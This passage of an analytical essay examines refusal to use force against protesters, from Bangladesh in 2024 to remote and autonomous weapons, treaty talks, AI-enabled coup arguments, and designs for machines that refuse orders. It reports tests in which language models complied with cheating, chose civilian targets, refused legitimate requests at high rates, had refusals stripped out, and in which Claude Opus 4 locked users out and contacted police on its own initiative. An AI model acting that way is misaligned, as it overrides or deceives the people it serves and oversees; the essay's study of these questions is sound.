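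OHCHR estimated that up to 1,400 people were killed, which ThePrint misreported as "at least 1,400". The health ministry had recorded 841 deaths, and an intelligence agency supplied 314 more names. OHCHR compared the ministry's data with other lists and removed duplicates, but it did not verify each death or attribute all of them to the state. A separate forensic sample of 130 deaths is better evidence of who did the killing, since 78% of the victims had died from weapons that state forces typically carried and civilians could not easily get.

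The army's part is less clear because it gave OHCHR no written information, and the investigators could not meet its leaders. On 3 August 2024, officers told the army chief that they did not want to shoot, and complained about particular incidents in which soldiers had used force. The United Nations had warned that Bangladesh could lose places in its peacekeeping missions, which reportedly made officers more reluctant to give orders to fire. But soldiers had also protected police who were shooting people, and an officer who refuses to shoot can still share responsibility if he gives such protection. One former senior official said the army's main role was to "boost the courage" of the forces in front.

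### The judgment against Sheikh Hasina

On 17 November 2025 Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal, a national court, convicted Hasina of crimes against humanity and sentenced her to death. Her own government had set up the court in 2010 to try crimes from the 1971 war of independence. The judges found that she had incited and ordered killings and failed to prevent them. They also sentenced her home affairs minister to death. The former police chief, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, pleaded guilty, testified against both and received five years in prison.

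The prosecution had a recorded phone call in which Hasina appears to say that she has authorised lethal weapons. Al-Mamun testified that the minister had told him she had given an instruction to use them. Like Soldiers G and H, he was an accomplice with a reason to blame someone else, but he gave his evidence in person and the recording supported it.

Critics object to how the court tested this evidence. Hasina had fled to India, and a lawyer she had not chosen defended her in her absence. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International said the trial was unfair, and Amnesty criticised its speed. The United Nations human rights office called the verdict important for the victims but regretted the death sentences. Hasina denied ordering the killings and called the tribunal rigged. She could appeal within 30 days only if she surrendered.

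Bangladesh asked India to hand her over. Later that month another court in Dhaka sentenced her to 21 years in prison for corruption. In February 2026 her party's main rival won an election in which her party could not take part.

The published evidence against Hasina is strong and would have been difficult to answer in any court. It is much less clear whether this tribunal would have reached the same verdict against a well-prepared defence. If she returns, the fair course would be a new trial with her own lawyers and no death penalty.

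### Refusers who turn out to be wrong

People who refuse to shoot deserve the same protection from hindsight as people who shoot. In May 2016 Stephen Mader, a police officer in Weirton, West Virginia, met a distressed young man who was holding a pistol and asking Mader to shoot him. Mader thought the man wanted to die rather than hurt anyone, and tried to talk to him. Two more officers arrived, and one of them shot the man dead after he waved the pistol, which turned out to be unloaded.

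The city dismissed Mader for failing to deal with a threat, and in 2018 it paid him $175,000 to settle his lawsuit. His decision looked right afterwards because the pistol turned out to be empty, but he hadn't known that when he made it. If the pistol had been loaded and the man had killed an officer, the same decision, made for the same reasons, would have looked terrible.

Suppose the man in the square really does have a gun, the lieutenant holds his fire, and the man kills two protesters. An investigator should first ask whether the lieutenant honestly thought shooting would be wrong. His radio messages at the time are better evidence of this than his testimony at a hearing a year later.

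An agent who delayed should also be judged on what he did to find out whether the reported threat was real. If he used the time to check the report and kept a marksman ready, he made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If he ignored the report because he didn't want to deal with it, he was careless, even if the policing rules did not yet allow him to shoot.

It matters that a soldier is open about refusing to fire, because other people may be relying on him. If he tells headquarters, it can send somebody else or move people out of danger, but nobody will do either if he pretends he is ready to shoot. A soldier may sometimes have good reason to hide a refusal, as Xu Qinxian's trial suggested, but he takes on more of the responsibility for what his superiors don't know.

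The two deaths should also count in judging him, though they don't prove he was careless. The worse the harm he could foresee from holding back, the more he should have done to check and protect people in some other way. The state may owe the families compensation even if he did nothing wrong.

A mistaken refusal is usually easier to excuse than a mistaken shooting, because an agent who is unsure and holds fire has normally followed the policing rules. This stops being true once the danger is plain and the agent has a duty to protect the victims, as at Uvalde.

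### What rehabilitation can repair

Some people who rightly refuse to use force suffer for it anyway. In May 1980, soldiers in the South Korean city of Gwangju attacked people protesting against martial law. Ahn Byung-ha, the provincial police chief, refused to use armed police against the protesters. The military government removed him, its investigators tortured him, and he died in 1988 after years of poor health. In 2017, the police promoted him posthumously.

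Honouring an officer long after he was punished for refusing to shoot can restore his family's good name, and sometimes brings a pension. It also shows serving officers that their institution now approves of his refusal. But it can't give him back his health or career, and it is easy for a government to do once the people who punished him have gone.

Some forms of rehabilitation do even less. In 2006 the British parliament pardoned 306 soldiers whom the army had shot for desertion, cowardice and similar offences in the First World War. The pardons left the convictions and sentences in place and gave the families no right to compensation. A court that overturns a refuser's conviction goes further, but it may do so just because his trial was unfair, without deciding whether he was right to refuse.

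## Remote and automated weapons used against protesters

In 1962, the tanks at the bridge in Novocherkassk did not fire because General Shaposhnikov refused to give the order and the crews would not fire without it. Governments can now use machines to do some of a crew's work. In nearly every known case a person still decides whether to use force, but that person may be watching the crowd on a screen from far away.

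### Who decides when a machine is involved

A person aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. People often confuse these with aiming aids, which help a soldier hit a target he has already chosen, and identification software, which matches faces in a crowd to a database so that police can find those people later.

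GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons, states that a weapon can be autonomous even if a person has told it what to look for. If an officer set a machine to shoot anyone who crossed a line after curfew, nobody would decide whether to shoot a particular person who crossed it. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where.

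| System | Who decides to use force | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tear-gas drone | A commander and the pilot | Either of them, up to the moment of release |
| Remote-controlled turret | A commander and the operator at the screen | Either of them, up to each shot |
| Aiming aid on a rifle | The soldier, though the sight times the shot | The soldier, by letting go of the trigger |
| Identification software | Officers who act on the match | The officer sent to make the arrest |
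| Autonomous weapon | Whoever describes the target and switches the weapon on | That person beforehand, or anyone able to switch it off in time |

### Drones with tear gas

In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf said it had sold a mining company 25 drones that fire pepper balls. Two years earlier, South African police had shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana. Pepper balls would probably have killed far fewer people. But the drones also make it easy to attack strikers, because nobody has to stand in front of them.

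Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones in March 2018 on Palestinians protesting near the fence between Gaza and Israel. A border police commander said the drones kept troops out of danger and reached places troops could not. Israeli forces also used live fire. A United Nations commission of inquiry counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations by the end of that year, 183 of them by live ammunition. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Israeli snipers had knowingly shot children, medics and journalists. Israel rejected the report as biased and said it was defending the fence against attacks organised by Hamas.

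In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones against farmers marching from neighbouring Punjab towards Delhi. The farmers flew kites to tangle the propellers. A Punjab government official wrote to his counterpart in Haryana to object to drones dropping gas on Punjab's side of the border. The pilots evidently did not refuse to drop the gas.

### The turret in Hebron

Haaretz reported in September 2022 that the Israeli army had mounted a remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The army said it was testing the turret for crowd dispersal and that this did not include live fire. Two months later the Associated Press reported that similar turrets over the al-Aroub refugee camp fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Their software follows a moving target, but the head of Smart Shooter, which makes the system, said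 a person always chooses the target.

Smart Shooter also makes a rifle sight. After a soldier marks a target and squeezes the trigger, the sight releases the shot only when it calculates that the bullet will hit. This should reduce the number of bystanders hit by stray bullets. It would also make it harder for a soldier to refuse quietly by aiming high and saying he missed, as he can with an ordinary rifle, because he would have to explain why he never marked a target.

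### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known police killing by robot followed a protest, but the man killed was not a protester. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, at the end of a march against police killings. He then held out in a college building, where he told officers during about two hours of negotiation that he wanted to kill more of them. The police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated the explosive beside him, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, said he had seen no other option, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

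People made every decision in Dallas. The robot had the benefit of letting the police kill Johnson without exposing an officer to his gun. It also raises the question of whether killing him then was necessary, since officers who can stay behind cover while a robot approaches a gunman may be able to wait longer, provided he can't reach anyone else. Johnson had killed several people that night and claimed to have planted bombs, so the police had better reason than most to think that waiting was dangerous.

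On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let the city's police use robots carrying explosives to kill people as a last resort. The board reversed its decision after a week of protest. Under the rule, a human would still have decided on every killing, but only a few senior officers could have authorised one, and they might not have been at the scene.

### What governments used in 2025 and 2026

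Authorities have recently used these technologies at protests mostly to watch and identify people. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls the use of surveillance drones to record protesters widespread, citing examples from France, Hong Kong and the occupied Palestinian territory. In June 2025 the United States flew Predator drones over Los Angeles for surveillance during protests against immigration raids. In January 2026 the press reported that American immigration agents were using face-recognition software on people protesting against their operations in Minneapolis.

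Hungary passed a law in March 2025 that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify and fine anyone who attended. More than 100,000 people marched anyway in June, and the police announced they would not take action against them. Software may be able to identify everyone in a crowd that large, but officials still decide whether to punish them.

Weapons with more autonomy have appeared in war. In 2021 a panel of United Nations experts wrote that armed drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not say they had killed anyone. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* cites a New York Times report that Russia is using drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike targets without a human making the final decision. One reportedly hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed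 three civilians. China has developed robotic dogs that carry rifles.

There is no publicly verified case of an autonomous weapon killing anyone at a protest. Human Rights Watch calls police use of such weapons "expected". A case could have gone unnoticed, because a video of a drone firing does not show whether a person triggered the shot. But people with ordinary guns committed the protest killings that investigators have examined in most detail, including those in Bangladesh in 2024.

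### The rules for assemblies

In its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants "without meaningful human intervention" after deployment must never be used to police an assembly. The rule does not depend on the weapon's accuracy, so it would cover even one that made fewer mistakes than a police officer.

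The wording concerns lethal force, so a machine that automatically fires tear gas at a crowd might fall outside it, although tear gas sometimes kills. A 2016 report by Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai, two independent experts appointed by the United Nations, set a broader standard that covers tear gas as well as bullets. As Human Rights Watch quotes it, officials must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The turret in Hebron meets this standard if its operator actually chooses each target and fires each shot. Smart Shooter's rifle sight is a borderline case, since the soldier can stop the shot but the sight determines exactly when it is fired.

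In a 2013 report, Heyns asked governments to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. Most of the report was about war, but he also warned that states might use the robots to suppress demonstrations. In 2014 he urged the United Nations to consider their use in policing as well as in war.

Human Rights Watch's first report on autonomous weapons and human rights, published in 2014 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, covered the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The 2025 report adds a chapter on assemblies. It points out that protesters carry helmets, gas masks and mock weapons, and that a machine might not be able to distinguish someone who starts a fight from someone defending himself. People may also behave oddly in front of an armed machine because they don't know what they are supposed to do, and the machine could mistake their fear for a threat. A police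 officer, by contrast, can calm a crowd by talking to it.

Some of these arguments are predictions about technology, and software has often done things that experts thought it could not. Better sensors might well tell a mock rifle from a real one. But the argument that these weapons frighten people away from protest does not depend on the machine making mistakes, because a government could keep people at home just by letting them know it had a perfectly accurate weapon.

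### The weapons talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have discussed a possible treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

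The experts' draft of December 2025 required human judgement and control to ensure that these weapons complied with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). That wording could have included human rights law, and therefore policing. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version, adopted in September, covers only humanitarian law. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

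In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and lets governments decide later whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit or regulate "under international humanitarian law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

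The outcome therefore does not cover policing. The convention, as amended in 2001, does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances. A new protocol may set its own scope, so the members could still extend one to protests, but they agreed on no step toward that in November. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that campaigners have repeatedly complained that the talks neglect the use of these weapons against a state's own people. The subject has had more attention at the General Assembly, where a meeting in May 2025 discussed policing, according to Human Rights Watch.

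A treaty about war could still protect protesters indirectly if it stopped anyone from building the weapons. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants governments to prohibit both developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. But the experts' final text dropped its references to design and development. Without them, a government could lawfully develop a weapon for its army and later give it to its riot police. The rules for war and policing can differ widely, as with tear gas, which the chemical weapons treaty bans as a method of warfare but permits for riot control.

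### The argument that automation removes refusal

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that seizing power, or keeping it unlawfully, has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to carry out orders and officials have to run the government, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. If AI systems do this work and obey whoever controls them, that person needs far fewer people.

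*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from the same year by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a similar loss without a coup. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over those roles, a government has less reason to listen to them, and a strike or a mutiny does it less harm.

Both works are mainly theoretical, but simple arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose that three in ten people would refuse to fire on a crowd, each deciding independently. A commander who orders ten soldiers to shoot can expect about seven to fire, and fewer if refusal spreads. If one operator controls ten guns instead, there is a 30% chance that he refuses and none of them fires. But the commander can replace an operator who refuses, and with three to choose from he has a 97% chance of finding one who will fire all ten. The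 operator also sits in a room with his superiors, where he can't see other units lowering their weapons or hear the crowd appeal to him.

People who make this argument can exaggerate what refusal achieves at present. In January 2026 the Iranian government had enough people willing to shoot that armed machines would have added little to its power. Automation would matter most where the security forces are wavering. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the government fell within two days of army officers telling their chief that they did not want to shoot. A few hundred armed drones with willing operators might have kept it in office longer, with terrible loss of life. A ruler in that position would need to replace only the units he counted on to hold the capital.

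### Arkin's case for machines without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until somebody has attacked. It doesn't get angry when a friend dies, and it is less likely to ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. Arkin's example of people ignoring such evidence is the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, although the ship's instruments showed that the plane was climbing.

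Arkin also cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical department. About one in ten admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property. Those who reported a lot of anger were more likely to have done so. His claim is about narrow tasks in war, and he has supported a moratorium until machines can meet a high standard.

Fear and anger cause some unlawful shootings at protests. If the guardsmen at Kent State fired out of fear, a machine in their place might have registered how far away most of the students were. Fear probably also explains some of the shooting by soldiers on Bloody Sunday.

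Panic explains the largest massacres much less well. General Dyer did not panic at Amritsar, and Lieutenant Dahan's platoon at Kafr Qasim was acting on orders. Panic could hardly have lasted for weeks in Bangladesh. The snipers at the Gaza fence had cover, distance and telescopic sights. Orders matter more than panic for the number of dead because ordered shootings tend to last longer and kill more people. Famous cases may therefore make ordered shootings seem more common than they are, since a frightened policeman who shoots one man attracts less notice.

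Arkin's machine would help prevent an ordered massacre only if it followed the law when its owner did not want it to. A government that had decided to kill protesters would presumably give it other instructions. Such a machine would carry them out without fear or what Heyns called the natural inhibition of humans against killing or hurting each other. At Józefów, that inhibition did not stop most of the men from killing, but it led some of them to get out of the firing squads.

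Remotely operated weapons can provide much of what Arkin wants without autonomy. A drone pilot two kilometres away has no reason to fear a stone, so he can wait and look again. In the square, an unarmed drone would be more useful to the lieutenant than an armed one, because it could fly close enough to show whether the man is holding a gun or a telephone. But a figure on a small screen may also be easier to shoot than a person across the street. Milgram's volunteers obeyed more often when they did not have to touch the victim.

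### Which steps still need people

For now, even a government with many armed drones depends heavily on people. It needs them to charge the batteries, load the ammunition, repair the motors and keep the radio links working. Drones can scatter a crowd, but people still have to make arrests, search buildings and guard television stations afterwards. Any of these people can refuse, and soldiers who object may be able to shoot the drones down.

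Technicians and programmers who work on remote and automated weapons have less chance to stop a particular killing than a soldier in the street does. A technician may arm a drone days before anyone knows where it will fly, and a programmer may have written the targeting software years earlier in another country. Neither sees the crowd, and both may find it easier to go along, like the volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments who left the switch to somebody else. A ruler can also pay a small technical staff well and choose it for loyalty, which is much harder with an army of conscripts.

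A technician who refuses to work on a remote or automated weapon because he suspects his government will use it against protesters is in the same weak legal position as a soldier who refuses to deploy. Before the weapon is used, he would have a hard time proving that his orders were manifestly unlawful.

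## Whether machines should be built to refuse or delay

Soldiers may obey unlawful orders because they fear losing their pensions or letting down their comrades. These pressures don't act on an armed drone, so designers could in principle make it better than a soldier at refusing such orders. A machine refuses only in the sense that its designers built it not to carry out certain commands and to report when it hasn't. It delays if they built it to wait for information or confirmation.

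Suppose headquarters gives up on the lieutenant and sends its order to ten armed drones above the square. The drones can fly and fire without a pilot. The crowd and the man with the supposed gun are still there. The drones' response depends on how someone designed them.

| Design | What it has to recognise | The order to clear the square | The man starts shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban on force against people | Whether anyone is in the line of fire | It does not fire | It does not fire |
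| Filter that blocks unlawful attacks | Who is attacking, who is nearby, which rules apply | It blocks the order, if it has the policing rules | It may allow a shot at him |
| Hold until a named person confirms | Who is confirming | It fires if somebody confirms | It waits, perhaps too long |
| System trained to follow the law | The facts and the law that governs them | It should refuse, unless a decree misleads it | It may fire at him |
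| General model that uses judgement | All of these, and the wider situation | It would probably refuse, but somebody might talk it round | Hard to predict |

### How each design works

The fixed ban is the easiest to get right, because the machine never has to distinguish a gun from a telephone. Its most reliable form is a drone with no weapon. An unarmed drone can't stop a real gunman, but the thirty soldiers in the square can. A ban that applies only at protests is weaker, because someone has to classify each situation as a protest or a battle, and a government that calls protesters terrorists will classify a protest as a battle.

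The best-known filter is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described in 2009, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. One part of the software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the weapon can fire. The attack must break none of the program's prohibitions and be required by at least one of its obligations. The governor then looks for the weapon and firing position that would harm the fewest civilians, and withholds fire if the expected harm is still too great. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cemeteries.

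This design sensibly keeps the weapon locked unless there is a positive reason to fire. But Arkin built it for war, and its rules come from the laws of war and from commanders. If headquarters labels everyone in the square as a hostile force, the governor will check the attack against the wrong rules. Under policing rules, it would have to recognise that a particular person is about to kill someone, which is much harder than finding a cemetery on a map.

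A machine that waits for confirmation needs almost no information about the crowd, but it must verify the identity of the person confirming. It could show him how many people are in the target area, require his name, and keep a record. Such a record would have helped the inquiry in Nepal, but it would not have stopped General Dyer, who would have confirmed at once. The hold is safer if the person confirming can see the crowd, as the lieutenant can, and if silence counts as a no, as Hackenberg treated it in Leipzig. People who get many such requests may start approving them out of habit.

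Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed "law-following AI" in a 2025 law review article. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that loYally serve their employers and break the law for them. They want designers to build agents that obey the people they work for but refuse to break important laws. They think this matters especially for agents that work for governments. The law would impose duties directly on these agents without treating them as people with rights.

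The difficulty is that someone has to decide, before an armed drone is deployed, which law it should follow. East German border guards had a statute that seemed to let them shoot. A drone trained to follow the newest decree might fire on people who break a curfew, while one trained to put human rights treaties first would not.

A general model could do more of what the lieutenant does. It might flag that the report concerns one man but the order covers two thousand people, request an explanation from headquarters, and suggest using a loudspeaker. But such a model could also be argued into shooting, for example if headquarters told it that the people sitting down were wearing bombs. Testers would also struggle to check its response to every possible wording of an order.

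### Should a machine reject a lawful order?

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, would give machines a wider power to refuse. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which several separate systems would each check one aspect of an order. The machine would reject unlawful orders. It would also reject a lawful order if it detected human error, including motives such as revenge or self-preservation. They think commanders' legal duty to take precautions will eventually require them to use such machines and respect their refusals. The paper is about war, and its most extreme case is the launch of a nuclear weapon.

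Dividing the checks is sensible, because engineers can test each one separately. Rejecting lawful orders because of the commander's motives is harder to defend. Policing rules allow an officer to shoot a gunman to save his own life, even though his motive is self-preservation. The commander's reasons for wanting the man in the crowd dead also don't affect whether that man is about to kill someone. An angry commander is more likely to be mistaken, though, so signs of anger could be a good reason for the machine to delay and ask for a second opinion.

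### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, which it uses to train them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes its statement that "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company's reasoning resembles the argument that automation removes human refusal. People who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to provide a similar check.

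Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allows the company's AI model, Claude, to object openly and decline to help. Anthropic writes that accepting oversight does not mean "blind obedience", but Claude should not lie, sabotage the work or resist people who have the authority to stop it. Anthropic ranks this limit above ethics and wants Claude to keep to it even when Claude is confident that it is right, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without anybody noticing.

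A drone built this way would tell headquarters that it won't fire, then let headquarters switch it off and send another. Like General Xu's open refusal, this protects the crowd only if no replacement is available.

Critics object to the document's authority and its scope. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, point out that the same company writes, interprets and can revise the document, whereas a state's constitution divides such powers. Abiri argues that public bodies should decide such principles. He notes that in 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with the company's by only about half, and he finds no sign of the experiment in the new document.

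The objection about scope is more damaging here, because the comparison with a soldier applies most clearly to models that aren't armed. Anthropic says the document covers its general-access models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A spokesperson told *Time* magazine that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained with the same constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder also quote court filings in which Anthropic describes its government model as "less prone to refuse" requests that the company would prohibit for civilians.

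The objection about authority is weaker for shooting peaceful protesters than for other subjects. Governments have already agreed by treaty not to kill people arbitrarily, and a company that trains a model to refuse to shoot such protesters is following that rule. The company has much less authority to settle questions that the law doesn't address or that voters disagree about.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

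The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of Anthropic's 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

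Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the president and his commanders decide how to use a weapon within the law, and its supplier has no say. Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's deputies, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception, and no commander would want to depend on such a call during a battle.

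On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism without first giving it a hearing, and had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see how anyone was using it. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

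A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but wrote that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court cited the model's reported refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

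On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

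Neither ruling decides whether a weapon may refuse an unlawful order. If the Washington ruling stands, though, an American company takes a serious commercial risk by training refusals into military software on its own initiative. The risk would presumably be lower if Congress or the contract required them. The dispute also shows that one supplier's refusal may achieve little, because the Pentagon replaced Anthropic much as headquarters might replace the lieutenant. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

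### Tests on language models

Several recent studies have tested how language models respond to improper requests or to choices that would harm civilians, but none tested an armed machine.

Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 on experiments in which people delegated small tasks, such as reporting the result of a die roll for money, to other people or to language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused, while the language models mostly complied. An explicit ban on cheating in the particular task made the models more honest than a general appeal to ethics did. If this carries over to weapons, "do not fire at anyone who is not attacking" may work better than "act ethically". But the models may treat killing people very differently from cheating at dice.

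Also in 2025, John Mavi and colleagues gave eight models requests that openly violated the laws of war. Most of the models refused. They were more likely to comply when a request used technical language or asked for computer code.

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, from the same year, put three models in charge of military decisions in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets without being told to, and the share of simulations in which a model did so ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as the crises went on.

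A 2026 study by Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, measured how often models make the opposite mistake of refusing legitimate requests. Army veterans wrote legitimate questions that a soldier might ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%. The company sells models that refuse less, so it had an interest in showing that refusals are a problem.

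These results suggest that a model may refuse a harmless question because it sounds violent, yet choose a civilian target when a game presents the choice as strategy. The studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

The tests are weak evidence of how a drone would behave above the square. The models read written descriptions, while a drone would have to work out from its camera who was holding what. Most weapon software isn't a general language model. Companies have also replaced many of the models in the 2025 studies, and newer ones may do better or worse. No published test seems to have ordered a current model to fire on a crowd through a simulated weapon and then varied what it could see and what its commander told it. Such a test would cost little and hurt nobody.

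### How machine refusal can fail

A machine can refuse when people need protection. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had intended this, and the company worked with the agency to fix it. There would be no time to fix a mistaken refusal in the square. If the man is aiming at the demonstrators beside him, a filter might count the people around him and block a lawful shot.

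The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what else could stop the attacker. With the invented numbers used earlier for the gunman, a wrongly blocked shot leads to about two deaths on average if nobody else can act, and fewer if a soldier can fire instead. If ten drones wrongly carry out the order to clear the square, they could kill hundreds. This is a good reason to accept a fair number of false refusals at a protest, but not to put a machine in sole charge of stopping gunmen.

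False data can defeat most of these designs. A commander can lie to a soldier too, but the soldier can look at the person he is told to shoot. A drone that relies only on a list of threats from headquarters has nothing to check it against. Designers could require the drone to confirm each threat with its own camera before firing. A dishonest commander would then have to defeat the camera check as well, but an attacker could keep the drone from firing by blinding the camera with a laser.

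Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten soldiers has a one in ten chance of failing to see that an order is unlawful. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. For ten identical drones with the same error rate and the same information, it is about one in ten. Real soldiers influence each other, so their advantage is much smaller. Identical machines also avoid the coordination problem that keeps soldiers from refusing, because if one refuses, they all do, but this means their owner has only one safeguard to defeat.

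Whoever controls an armed machine may be able to remove its refusals much more easily than he could persuade a battalion of reluctant policemen to shoot. FitzGerald and his colleagues used a known technique to suppress refusals in a military model. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%.

Engineers can make a machine's built-in refusal harder to remove by putting it in the hardware, requiring several people to approve any change, and letting outside inspectors check the software. Each extra person might refuse or tell a journalist. But a government that owns the machines and controls the inspectors will eventually manage to remove it. Built-in refusal is therefore more useful against a local commander who exceeds his orders than against a government that has planned a massacre for months.

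A remaining objection is that unelected designers would decide what is lawful. Hegseth and Abiri, who would agree on little else, both dislike leaving such decisions to a company. The best answer is for a legislature to write the rule, publish it and require every supplier to follow it. The rule could require machines to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, which would leave doubtful ones to people and give designers less to decide. Relying on a legislature fails in a dictatorship, where the legislature does what the ruler wants.

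### Why withholding force needs less trust

At My Lai, Hugh Thompson told his helicopter crew to shoot American soldiers if they fired on the villagers. He was right, but it would be reckless to build a machine that could make the same decision.

A machine can withhold fire after finding only that nobody has given it a good enough reason to shoot. Before using force against its commanders, it must correctly judge who is in the wrong, what they are about to do, whether force would stop them, and whether the result would be better. If it got each of these right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

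Deceiving a machine that can only withhold force stops it from firing, while deceiving one that may attack its commanders lets the liar choose whom it shoots. This is a practical worry. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes found evidence, made up by the testers, of serious wrongdoing by its users. When the instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it often locked the users out of their computers or wrote to the police and the press.

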